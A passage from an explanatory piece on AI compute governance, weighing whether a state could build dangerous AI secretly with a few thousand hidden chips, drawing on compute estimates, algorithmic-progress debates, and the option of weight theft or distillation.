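The forensic estimates for Chinese models are stronger evidence for this side. At the top of Unemployment Labs' range, 3,000 Blackwells would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 75 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is less than 1 percent of the frontier run estimated above, yet it was enough for some of China's leading models. But their developers also used chips for experiments, and they could learn from the published work of companies with far more compute. A secret project could learn from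 such work too, as long as others kept publishing.

The dispute is partly about future algorithms. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied, without citing a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small laboratories are unlikely to make such a discovery. The commenter who gave the 10 percent estimate considers sudden breakthroughs at low compute rare, since people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. But a secret project would not have to make the discovery itself. If a large developer published a method that also worked on a small cluster, thousands of hidden chips could become dangerous without any change that a satellite or customs officer could detect.

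The two sides often assume different goals for the state hiding compute. A state that wants to overtake the leading developers probably needs at least several hundred thousand H100e, and present evidence suggests it would struggle to keep a project of that size secret for years. A few thousand chips would be a poor bet for that goal, but a reasonable one for a state that wants a capability others already have and can wait until training takes less compute.

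A secret project might also avoid most of the training by stealing a finished model's weights or by distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. It would then need chips mainly to run the model, and much of the comparison with frontier training runs would no longer apply. The AI Futures Project lists the gains from distillation and the prevention of theft among its open questions. In its scenario, governments pause the development of more capable models until January 2030, when they become confident that they can protect the weights.
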